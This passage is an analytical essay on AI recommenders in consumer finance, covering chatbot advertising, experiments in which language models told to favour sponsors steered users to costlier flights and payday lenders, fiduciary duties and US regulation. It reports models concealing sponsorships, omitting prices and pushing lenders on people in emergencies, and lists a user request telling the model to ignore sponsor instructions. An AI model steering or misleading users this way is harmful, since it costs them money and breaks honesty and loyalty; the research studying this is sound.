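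In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. These measures are useful for detecting annoyance, but they would not detect losses that users never discover.

In April, soon after launch, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) pointed out that in August, OpenAI's February announcement still said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics". In Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wasn't widely including ads in financial conversations but might show them in limited circumstances.

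As of 20 November, the policy lets approved US advertisers promote products including credit cards, personal loans, mortgages, insurance and brokerages, so someone comparing credit cards may see an ad for one. It bans ads for debt settlement, credit repair and debt assistance, and bars all ads from conversations that reveal "serious financial hardship". Someone who can't pay the rent should therefore see no ads, provided the software detects the hardship. The policy doesn't name payday loans, so it is unclear whether a payday lender could be approved under personal loans.

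In September, OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as business-sponsored agents that users can talk to after clicking an ad. Sponsors have reason to want these agents to promote their products, and experiments with other chatbots show how models respond when instructed to do so.

### A travel assistant with sponsors

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking website. A simulated user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to recommend one of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $699.

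The system prompt encouraged the model to favour sponsors but didn't order it to. One version read, "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". Two other wordings produced no significant difference. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

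Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and GPT-5.1 in 50%. The paper reports inconsistent rates for some individual models, so the averages across models are safer to rely on. For example, the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer users as 27% in one place and 0% in another.

Models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight to apparently wealthy users 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for poorer users. The wealthy users had jobs such as neurosurgeon or senior attorney, while the poorer ones had jobs such as fast-food or warehouse work. But the wealthy users were going to a concert or on holiday, and the poorer ones were dealing with an urgent problem at home, so the gap may partly reflect the reason for the trip. Neither group got anything extra for the higher fare, though the wealthy users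 could more easily afford it.

Asking models to reason before answering widened the gap between wealthy and poorer users. It raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by 17.5 percentage points for wealthy users and lowered it by 9 points for poorer ones, although the decrease was within the margin of error.

In a second experiment, the user named the cheaper flight and asked to book it. Every model still sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. They hid the sponsorship in 65% of these cases on average and left out the flight's price in 21%. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a check for factual errors alone would have passed all of these replies.

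Wu and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A provider therefore has to test such an instruction together with its instructions about sponsors, rather than assume that one will cancel out the other.

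### Separating habit from incentives

A model might recommend a sponsor because the commission is high, because the user can afford it, or simply because the prompt mentions sponsors. To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had, from $400 to $200,000, and whether the commission was 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted this equation to each model's recommendations:

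log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β* × user term + *γ* × company term

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is zero when *p* is 50% and rises as *p* does. The other parts are:

- *α* is the model's base tendency to recommend the sponsor when the other two terms are at their average values.
- The user term is the cheaper price minus the sponsored price, divided by the user's wealth. *β* is the weight the model gives it.
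- The company term is the commission in dollars, and *γ* is its weight.

Suppose the flights cost $600 and $1,350. The extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. At a 10% commission, the website earns $135 on the more expensive flight. The researchers divide each term by its standard deviation so that *β* and *γ* are comparable.

For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the base tendency was 33% (log-odds of −0.71), *β* was 0.81 and *γ* was 0.35. If a richer user raises the user term by one standard deviation, the log-odds become −0.71 + 0.81 = 0.10, and the chance of a sponsored recommendation rises to 53%. If the commission rises by one standard deviation instead, the chance rises only to 41%.

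Most models also responded more to the user's wealth than to the commission. With reasoning, many had a *γ* close to zero, so they favoured the sponsor about as often for a 1% commission as for 20%. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, by contrast, the human adviser's bias grows with the difference in pay. Lowering the commission might have little effect on such a chatbot's recommendations unless the provider also changed the prompt.

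Reasoning also seemed to help more here than in the first experiment. It lowered the base tendency in 17 of the 19 models tested with and without it, and for GPT-5.1 the tendency fell from 93% to 33%. Reasoning may help more when the prompt states the user's wealth and the website's commission. But the equation fits most models' choices only loosely, and a model that already recommends the sponsor almost every time can hardly do so more often when the commission rises.

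When the user had enough money only for the cheaper flight, models recommended the expensive, sponsored one 21% of the time on average. When the user couldn't afford either flight, they recommended the sponsored one 31.5% of the time.

### Payday lenders

In the experiment closest to consumer finance, a user described an emergency, such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent or unable to buy insulin for a younger brother, and asked what to do. The system prompt included an instruction to promote two payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit".

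Nine of the ten models in this test recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 1% of trials or fewer. Every model had the same instructions, so the difference probably comes from training. Claude's result also shows that a model can treat the condition about the user's benefit as a reason not to promote any of the lenders.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each experiment had 100 trials per model. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 of their trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

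These totals may be somewhat too high. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, so "avoid payday loans" would count. They inspected 30 replies and estimated that such errors affected less than 2%, but that sample is too small to support the estimate. Even if it contained no errors, the true share could be around 10%. At that rate, the open models would still have promoted lenders in about 86% of trials.

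Recommending a payday lender isn't always bad advice, either, since some borrowers have no cheaper way to cover an emergency. A reply that sends the user straight to SpeedyCash would be much worse for them than one that mentions a lender as a last resort, after suggesting a credit union and a call to the landlord, but the keyword count doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Asking for a comparison table

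Maier and colleagues also tested what users can do to protect themselves. They added one of four short requests to the user's message in the flight experiment and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added by the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
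| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Make a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone cut the open models' rate to 2.4%, so the table may have contributed little. When two flights differ mainly in price, asking for the cheapest nearly settles the choice.

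Choosing a loan is harder because the lender with the lowest interest rate may charge a large fee or reject the applicant, and the best option may be to borrow nothing. In the payday experiment, the model also had no list of alternatives to put in a table. If it compared only the two sponsors, the user would not learn about cheaper credit elsewhere.

Maier and colleagues argue that someone in financial distress cannot shop around, and that neither user education nor comparison sites would protect them. They see safety training as the only control left. The argument is plausible, but they tested the four requests only on flights. A request such as "list every way I could cover this bill, including ones that cost nothing" might help with loans too, if the person knew to ask. Comparison sites, which they expect to limit overcharging in ordinary markets, often earn commissions themselves.

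### How much the experiments show

The replication supports the general pattern more strongly than the exact rates. All ten open models recommended the sponsored flight more often to wealthier users. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7 points.

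Maier and colleagues also report a base tendency of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a log-odds value that converts to a probability of about 0.69. The original paper reports a probability of 0.86, so the two results are further apart than the near match Maier and colleagues describe.

The rates also depend on which model scores the replies. Both teams used a language model to classify the replies about flights. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three different models, the sponsored rates were 47%, 65% and 71%. In an early version of their test, the scoring model could read the tested model's private reasoning, and it counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. That version measured a hidden sponsorship rate of 3%, compared with 72% for the open models in the final version.

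Every trial also began with an instruction to favour sponsors, so the results don't show what models do by default. Whether a model should follow such an instruction depends partly on what its developer owes the user. OpenAI states that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, so these rates are not estimates for ChatGPT. They are more relevant to a shop's or lender's own assistant, which may well have similar instructions.

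The users were also simulated, so nobody actually overpaid for a flight or took out a loan. Real customers might notice that a fare was twice as high and refuse it, but they would find it harder to spot an unsuitable loan. Flights were convenient to test because the cheaper one was clearly better for almost everyone. Testing credit cards the same way would first require a way to work out which card was best for each user.

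Larger or newer models won't necessarily treat users better. In Wu and colleagues' tests, larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Of the twelve models that Maier and colleagues tested, two of the newest, Qwen releases from February and April 2026, had the highest rates of sponsored recommendations, at 81% and 73%.

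No published study appears to have retested either experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent work, *Loyalty Capture* (2026), gives frontier models a business decision that affects an executive's pay. In one trial, profit was $30,000 short of the target for a $250,000 bonus, and the model calculated that ending a research programme would close the gap. The paper finds that models can openly cite the bonus as a business reason for their advice without treating it as a conflict of interest. A chatbot could likewise tell a borrower that a lender sponsors it and still recommend that lender's loan.

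## The duty of loyalty and whether disclosure is enough

A chatbot can recommend its sponsor's loan without making a single false statement, and the borrower may even end up slightly better off. Whether the chatbot's provider has wronged her depends on what it owed her. Most sellers owe their customers honesty and not much else. A trustee must also use her discretion in the beneficiary's interest rather than her own. This is the duty of loyalty, and anyone who owes it is a fiduciary. Statutes impose it on only some financial firms, but a provider might owe it morally even where no statute applies.

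### The argument for loyalty

The fullest recent argument that it does comes from Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. It concerns AI assistants in general. Applied to financial recommenders, it runs like this:

1. The provider has discretion over what the consumer sees.
2. The consumer cannot check how the provider uses that discretion.
3. The system invites her to rely on it.
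4. Whoever invites such reliance must use the discretion in the other person's interest.

So the provider owes the consumer loyalty.

The first premise is hard to deny. PicPay picks 15 suggestions from more than 50,000 items, and any provider can change its objective after a customer signs up.

A borrower has limited means of checking whether a loan recommender serves her interests. She can compare the loan at the top of the list with loans she finds elsewhere, but she can't see what the list left out or why, and she can't see the training data or the provider's own tests. She could try another site, but it may earn commissions too.

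The argument depends most on its third premise. As Lange points out, discretion over someone's welfare isn't enough to make a fiduciary, since employers have plenty of it and don't owe their staff this kind of loyalty. A fiduciary must also have given an undertaking, which is an express or implied commitment to act for the other person, on which that person reasonably relies. A provider can give one through the design of its product, without a signature. For example, a provider whose robo-adviser asks about your retirement and then shows you "your plan" has implied that it will act for you.

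Lange looks for three signs of a strong undertaking: the system is meant to give sensitive advice or support, it encourages people to disclose a lot, and it is meant for repeated use. A general-purpose chatbot shows all three when someone has used it for months and told it about her debts. A comparison site she visits once is a weaker case, and Lange does not extend the argument to digital platforms generally.

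In finance, though, length of use seems a poor guide to whether a recommender owes someone a duty of loyalty. Someone can type her income and debts into a form in five minutes and then spend four years repaying the loan the recommender suggested. If she relied on that suggestion, the shortness of her visit doesn't excuse misusing her trust.

The fourth premise is a moral principle, and its main support is that people already accept it for trustees, lawyers and doctors. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, asks the reader to imagine physicians without a duty of loyalty. An unscrupulous one could sell a patient an expensive treatment that did nothing, and the patient would have no way of knowing. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the law on people who act for others. They find that current technical work on alignment omits loyalty and conflicts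 of interest, and argue that it should address both.

### Shops, small print and shareholders

A supermarket decides what goes at eye level, and shoppers can't see the supplier deals behind the display, yet few people think the supermarket owes them loyalty. Lange replies that an ordinary sale is a single exchange over a specified good, while an assistant gives continuing support.

The third premise answers the objection better. A supermarket doesn't ask about your blood pressure and then tell you which soup to buy. If it did, and chose the soup whose supplier paid it the most, you would have reason to complain. The UK Supreme Court made a similar distinction when it treated car dealers as sellers with interests of their own. The objection therefore limits the argument but doesn't defeat it. An app that plainly exists to show one lender's products owes its visitors honesty, but probably not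 loyalty.

A related objection is that software is only a tool and cannot owe anyone a duty. Erickson answers that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the software.

If the duty comes from an undertaking, providers can try to avoid it by writing "for information only, not advice" into the terms of service. Lange notes that fiduciary law typically holds people to what they promised through their conduct, even where the contract disavows it. That seems morally right when the terms contradict what is on the screen, because a consumer who never opened the terms acts on the words "recommended for you".

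A disclaimer that really changed her expectations would be different. Suppose the top of the list read, "We show only lenders that pay us, in order of how much they pay." She would have little reason to rely on the order, and the case for loyalty would mostly disappear. (So would many of her clicks, which may be why such notices are rare.)

The best-known objection to a duty of loyalty concerns shareholders. Jack Balkin, a law professor, proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their patients and clients. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, replied that this would fix only a small part of what is wrong with the platforms. Even that, they argued, would require weakening directors' duties to shareholders, undermining the principles of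 fiduciary law, or both, because directors cannot be loyal to two groups whose interests conflict.

*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) takes Balkin's side. The simplest answer is that directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, while the company owes a separate duty to its clients. Listed companies own investment advisers and trust banks, and their shareholders expect the profits left after the firm has treated its clients loyally, just as they expect those left after tax.

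The objection is stronger for a firm whose income depends on the conflict of interest. A comparison site that ranks lenders by what they pay can't become loyal without finding another source of income, and its shareholders would lose money. That loss is real, but it doesn't show that the duty is incoherent.

Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary label would make people complacent about the platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. Lange proposes the duty as a complement to regulation and applies it to a narrower set of systems. Even so, he warns that a developer could take weaker measures than the duty requires, claim to comply and leave the conflict unresolved.

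Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two scholars of law and economics, reject the idea that loyalty is a special kind of duty. In their view, fiduciary duties are default contract terms that the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over the matter. Lange holds only that the duties go beyond what the parties wrote down, and leaves this dispute open.

In finance, the contract view often leads to the same conclusion. In the $4,000 card debt example, ranking by consumer gain cost the provider $8.50 per person and was worth $40.40 to each consumer, on average. If both sides had known those figures, they could have agreed on the loyal ranking for any fee between the two amounts.

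The two views differ most over waivers. If loyalty is a default term, a client can trade it for a lower price, as an informed Schwab client might have done by accepting the cash holding instead of paying an advisory fee. But the default matters a great deal when most clients don't understand the trade. The fact that informed people might agree to a waiver doesn't justify hiding one from clients.

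### Two funds that both fit

Loyalty is easy to confuse with the other things that a provider owes. An invented case separates them.

A woman has $20,000 to invest for retirement and wants a fund that tracks the world's stock markets. A robo-adviser offers two such funds, which hold the same shares. One charges 0.6% a year and the other 0.1%. The robo-adviser recommends the more expensive fund and states its fee correctly. She pays about $120 in the first year when she could have paid $20.

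The recommendation is suitable because the fund fits her needs, her means and her attitude to risk. Suitability depends only on whether the product fits the person, so it doesn't matter that an otherwise identical fund costs less. The recommendation is also honest, as long as the fund isn't described on the screen as the best or the cheapest.

Candour requires more than honesty. Lange defines it as disclosing the material facts that people need to protect their interests, and the existence of an identical fund at a sixth of the price is surely one of them.

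Whether the provider failed in care or in loyalty depends on why it ranked the more expensive fund first. If it never compared the fees, it failed in care, which requires competent judgment and an effort to find out what it could have known. That would be true even if it had picked the cheaper fund by luck. But if the provider knew about both funds and chose the one that paid it a commission, it was disloyal. The recommendation and the customer's $100 loss are the same in both cases, so an auditor who sees only the recommendation can't tell which duty the provider breached.

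A failure of competence can also become a failure of loyalty. Lange gives the example of satisfaction ratings, which are an imperfect proxy for users' interests. Relying on them is at first a problem of competence, but it may become one of loyalty once the developer knows that the proxy fails and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. The same applies to a robo-adviser firm that learns its fee data is out of date and doesn't update it because the old data favours the firm's own funds.

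Lange adds a duty of good faith, which concerns a provider's reasons for changing the system. Suppose the homeowner who likes to prepay her mortgage has a banking agent that does it for her. If an update starts sending the money to savings because the provider thinks that wiser, she has a complaint even though she will be $150 a year richer. The provider earned nothing from the change and may have announced it in advance, but she never authorised the provider to decide what was good for her.

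### Disloyalty without a loss

A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she personally profits from has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds. Lange uses this example to argue that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty whether or not anyone is harmed. The beneficiary is entitled to judgment she can rely on, and conflicted judgment isn't reliable even when it turns out to be correct.

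Many people will find this too strict, because it is hard to say what the customer lost if the commission never changed a recommendation. Lange also writes that loyalty allows a firm to have commercial interests so long as they don't subordinate the user's, which is hard to reconcile with treating every conflict as a breach. A more defensible claim is that a firm breaches its duty only when it exercises judgment that a conflicting interest is free to influence. A provider that earns unequal commissions, but prevents them from influencing either the ranking software or the people who design it, would then have a conflict without being disloyal.

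The practical case for a rule that doesn't depend on harm is stronger. Proving a loss means showing what the customer would have got otherwise, which is still in dispute for UK motor finance. If a claim of disloyalty required proof of loss, most disloyalty would go unchallenged.

Lange also argues that correcting a system's outputs leaves the conflict of interest in place. If a regulator spots the 0.6% fund and the robo-adviser moves the cheaper one to the top, the firm still earns more from expensive funds, and it still controls the next update, the default settings and the wording on the page. Passing a test in June is therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave in October.

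A provider must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that the interest doesn't shape its judgment. If that also fails, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange suggests neutralising conflicts by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design what users see. An independent reviewer should check the training and testing, and the firm should record the reasons for its decisions and make specific people accountable for them.

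Lange thinks loyalty is harder for AI assistants than for human financial advisers, because an adviser's commission is separate from their advice, while a commercial assistant's engagement metric is closely tied to what its developer optimises. This comparison is too generous to human advisers, given how readily Indian insurance agents changed their recommendations to avoid disclosing a commission. The difficulty also varies between recommenders. If a written formula produces the ranking, the provider can quickly delete the commission term. It can't do that with a chatbot that learned from clicks, or with a model trained on sales that commissions had already influenced.

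### Disclosing the conflict

Providers have an obvious reason to prefer disclosure as a lighter remedy, since it lets them keep the commission if they tell the customer about it. Even advocates of fiduciary duties give disclosure a large role. In Erickson's example, if a user asks a chatbot about small-business loans, a platform that has taken money from payday lenders would have to say so. For more harmful conflicts, the chatbot might decline to answer.

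Disclosure works only if customers can estimate how much the conflict has distorted the advice and correct for it, and if the disclosure itself does them no new harm. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from about three feet away, with advice from another volunteer who had examined the jar closely. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, while some advisers earned more when the guess was too high.

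The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested $16.48. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $20.16 when the guesser didn't know about the incentive and $24.16 when a note disclosed it. The guessers' average error rose from $5.14 without disclosure to $6.69 with it.

The result is harder to interpret because people tended to guess too low for the jars, so an inflated suggestion sometimes moved a guess closer to the truth. A second experiment, which Cain describes in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. The experiment paired 261 people as advisers and estimators, and each pair worked together on all four houses. Only the advisers saw tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes. When disclosure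 was required, advisers had to write out by hand how they were paid.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy, disclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's estimate | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

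Estimators discounted the advice by about $25,600 when they knew about the conflict, compared with $11,200 when they didn't. But the advisers had added $19,000 to their suggestions, which more than cancelled the larger discount. The average estimate rose, though this could be chance, and estimators' earnings fell by more than a third, which was statistically significant.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why advisers might behave this way. They may exaggerate strategically to make up for the discounting they expect from listeners. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect known as moral licensing.

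Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain reports a test in which 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer in a particular direction, but these warnings made no significant difference.

The advisers in those experiments were participants playing a role for a few dollars, and later work suggests that the setting matters. Sah (*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, 2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias as well as increase it, because it reminds advisers of the norms of their role. Non-experts giving financial advice tended to become more biased, apparently because they saw self-interest as normal in that setting. Professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms often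 put clients first, typically became less biased.

Others doubt that the encouraging results will carry over to ordinary life. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers often believe their own biased advice, which makes the bias harder to notice.

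The advisers in these experiments were people, not software. A ranking model feels no guilt, so moral licensing can affect only the people who set its objective. But the model can still learn to exaggerate without any manager intending it. If a commission notice reduces the number of applications and the provider keeps training on applications, the system will learn whatever wording and placement brings the number back up.

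The usual notice is also too vague to act on. A cardholder with $4,000 of debt who reads "We may earn a commission" doesn't learn that the site earns $400 from the loan and $150 from the balance transfer. Even if she knew those figures, she wouldn't know that the transfer saves her $800 more than the loan. She needs to see the other product, which a notice about the provider's income doesn't include. Lange also observes that people forget a warning given when they sign up, or assume that the present conversation is an exception. Some of the chatbots in the flight experiments usually didn't mention the sponsorship.

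### Leaving it to competition

If consumers could recognise a loyal recommender, they would move to it, and providers might not need a duty of loyalty. Deck and Tracy found some support for this in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make advice worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But a coin jar has a definite value, and advisers can earn a reputation for honesty more easily when customers eventually find out who was right.

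In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested more directly whether people can tell a good ranking from a biased one. Schleef first measured 298 people's attitudes to risk by asking what guaranteed amount they would accept instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing. The participants then chose from lists of ten lotteries, each paying $0, $5 or $10 with stated probabilities.

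One algorithm ranked the lotteries by the person's own expected utility. The other, the platform algorithm, also favored lotteries with low expected payouts. It could still suit a cautious person by ranking safe lotteries near the top, but those tended to have low expected payouts. Each person made ten choices with each algorithm. The screen labelled the algorithms Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2 and didn't explain how they worked.

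With the platform algorithm, people chose lotteries worth $0.72 less on average, a loss of about 13%. They picked from nearly two places further down the list, but that recovered only part of the loss.

Next, each person received $1 and could spend some of it to change the odds of getting a particular algorithm for the last ten choices. The odds started at 50–50. Of the 298 people, 150 paid for a better chance of the loyal algorithm, 88 paid for a better chance of the biased one, and 60 paid nothing. On average, people spent $0.13 in favour of the loyal algorithm, and each extra dollar of estimated gain from it raised the payment by only $0.15. Schleef concludes that people underestimate what a better algorithm is worth, so giving them a choice may not protect them.

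The prices make that conclusion doubtful. Each extra percentage point of probability of getting the loyal algorithm cost 2 cents. The algorithm was worth only 72 cents to the average person, because only one of the last ten choices could count towards the payout, so an extra percentage point was worth 0.72 cents. Going by expected winnings alone, nobody should have paid anything unless they stood to gain more than $2 from the algorithm, so a small payment could be sensible, or even too high. The estimate of $0.15 is also imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly $0.01 to $0.29.

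The 88 people who paid for the biased algorithm are better evidence that choice is a weak safeguard. Most of them probably misjudged which list served them better, even though they had used each algorithm for ten rounds and could see every probability on the screen. Someone choosing a mortgage usually sees one ranking, once, and may not learn for years what another would have offered. A few of the 88 may have been right to prefer the biased algorithm, since the loyal one relied on a single measurement of their attitude to risk, and people using it still picked the third lottery on the list, on average, when the first should have been best for them.

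## What the law requires of a recommender's objective

The law rarely mentions the quantity a recommender maximises. It limits that objective indirectly, through rules on what a provider tells people, which products it may suggest, whose interest it must serve or how its customers fare. The rules also differ by country, by product and by whether the provider needs a licence. In the US, an app that suggests both a fund and a credit card may owe the customer a duty of loyalty when it suggests the fund, but little more than honesty when it suggests the card.

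### Five standards applied to one debt

If the cardholder who owes $4,000 qualifies for both of the main options, Option A (the balance transfer) would save her $840 and pay the provider $150. Option B (the loan) would save her $40 and pay the provider $400.

| Standard | What it forbids in the objective | May the provider put B above A? |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | Nothing, but the provider may not misdescribe the ranking | Yes, if it doesn't present the ranking as impartial |
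| Suitability | Recommending products that don't fit the person | Probably, since she can use the loan and gains a little |
| Best interest | Putting the provider's pay ahead of her gain | No, if A is among the products it offers |
| Full loyalty | Letting the provider's pay influence the ranking at all | No |
| Good outcomes | Pursuing a goal that foreseeably leaves customers worse off than they need be | Hard to defend once the provider knows the figures |

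A programmer would implement these standards in different places. A ban on deception affects the text on the screen, and suitability is a filter that runs before the ranking. Best interest constrains how the products that pass the filter are ranked. Loyalty restricts the inputs, so a loyal provider would remove commission from the ranking formula even if A would rank first either way. A good-outcomes standard requires the provider to check later what happened to the people who followed its recommendations.

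The last standard differs from loyalty in more than strictness. A loyal provider can make an honest mistake about which borrowers will keep up their payments, and under an outcomes standard it would be expected to notice and correct the mistake. None of the five standards clearly requires a site to suggest option D, repaying $500 from idle cash, and a site that only compares credit products can argue that such advice isn't its job.

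### Advice about investments in the United States

Most American robo-advisers are investment advisers under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which makes them fiduciaries. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, an adviser owes its client a duty of care, which includes giving advice in the client's best interest, and a duty of loyalty, which means not placing its own interest ahead of the client's.

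This is weaker than the loyalty in the table, because the adviser may disclose a conflict of interest instead of eliminating it, as long as the disclosure is full and fair enough for the client to give informed consent. A robo-adviser's formula may therefore contain a term for the firm's revenue if the client understands and accepts it. In Schwab's case, the SEC objected to what the firm had told clients about the cash in its portfolios, not to the cash itself.

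Regulation Best Interest, which took effect in 2020, covers stockbrokers, including trading apps. When a broker recommends a security to a retail customer, it must act in the customer's best interest at that moment and not put its own interest first. It must understand the product's risks and costs and consider reasonably available alternatives. It must also disclose its conflicts of interest, mitigate those created by individual staff's incentives, and eliminate short-term sales contests for particular securities.

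The rule would make it hard to recommend a fund that charges 0.6% when the broker also offers an identical one at 0.1%. But a broker may offer a limited menu and doesn't have to find the best product on the market. A firm could leave the cheaper fund off the menu and rank the rest fairly, and an audit of the ranking alone would find nothing wrong.

The rule also applies only to recommendations. A list of the day's most-traded stocks may not count as one, although such lists influence what people buy. An app can therefore optimize the list to increase trading without necessarily having to meet the best-interest standard.

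### Loans and credit cards in the United States

Neither of these duties covers our cardholder, because a card and a personal loan aren't securities. Her main federal protection is a ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which the CFPB enforces. An older ban on unfair or deceptive practices, enforced by the FTC, covers many companies outside banking.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the decision. The FTC applied this standard in its cases against LendEDU and Credit Karma. A site that ranked loans by commission and said so plainly would probably not be deceptive under this standard.

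Unfairness is harder to prove here. It requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The cardholder who takes the loan is $40 better off than if she had done nothing. She could have found the balance transfer on another site, so the provider would say she could have avoided the loss.

The ban on abusive practices comes closest to the moral case for loyalty. Among other things, it forbids a firm from taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on the firm to act in her interests. A firm can violate the ban without lying. In Circular 2024-01, issued in February 2024, the CFPB applied the ban to comparison sites and to lead generators, which sell lenders the details of likely borrowers. It said a site could break the law by steering people towards products because those products earned the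 site more money, if people reasonably relied on the site to act in their interests.

On that reading, a page headed "your best loan matches" could not use a $400 payment as a reason to rank the loan first. The circular came close to regulating the objective, since the violation depended on the reason for the ranking.

The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute it interpreted is still in force, and state attorneys general can bring cases under it. But there is no longer federal guidance that commission-based ranking can be abusive, and a court would have to reach that conclusion itself.

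### The SEC's attempt to regulate optimisation

One American proposal did address what software maximises. In August 2023, the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) proposed rules for brokers and investment advisers that use such software with investors. The SEC accepted that the technology could improve access, efficiency and returns. But it worried that firms might, intentionally or not, optimise for their own interests, such as commissions on trades or sales of their own products, and that software could spread the harm faster and further than a human adviser could.

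The proposal defined a covered technology as a model, algorithm or similar method that would "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct investment-related behaviors or outcomes". A firm had a conflict of interest whenever it used such a technology in an interaction with an investor and the technology took any interest of the firm into account. Interactions included far more than recommendations, so a push notification or the design of a trading screen could count.

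A firm would have had to work through four steps:

1. Test each covered technology, before using it and from time to time afterwards, to find any conflicts.
2. Decide whether a conflict placed the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests.
3. If it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.
4. Keep written policies and records of all this.

The third step departed most from existing law, because an adviser could no longer have kept a harmful revenue term in its formula just by disclosing it to clients.

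The card debt shows how the second step would work, although the proposal covered only investments. Suppose a provider scores each option like this:

score = expected consumer gain + *k* × expected commission

The balance transfer scores 42 + 7.5*k* and the loan scores 1.6 + 16*k*. Any *k* above zero creates a conflict, because the formula then includes the firm's pay, but the loan ranks first only when *k* is above about 4.75. A provider that valued a dollar for itself as much as a dollar for the customer (*k* = 1) would still recommend the balance transfer.

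If the loan instead had an expected gain of $40 and the same expected commission of $16, the order would flip once *k* rose above about 0.24, so the formula with *k* equal to 1 would now put the firm's interest first. Whether a given weight is harmful therefore depends on which products are being compared. A firm would have had to test its formula across many customers and products, or delete the commission term.

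Deleting the revenue term wouldn't always be enough. If a broker earns money on each trade and trains its app to increase trading, the model serves the firm's interest even if revenue appears nowhere in the code. The SEC discussed an alternative that would have excused firms from testing technologies that use large datasets when they had no reason to think the data favoured them. Its main proposal had no such exemption, which seems right because a system can easily learn to favour expensive funds from the records of commission-paid advisers.

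Trade bodies for brokers and fund managers opposed the proposal, arguing that its definition of covered technology could include a spreadsheet or a retirement calculator. They had a point, since the SEC's own description of covered technologies ranged from large language models to lookup tables. They also objected that almost any business tool takes the firm's interest into account in some way, so firms would have to test and document thousands of harmless uses, and some would withdraw tools that helped investors.

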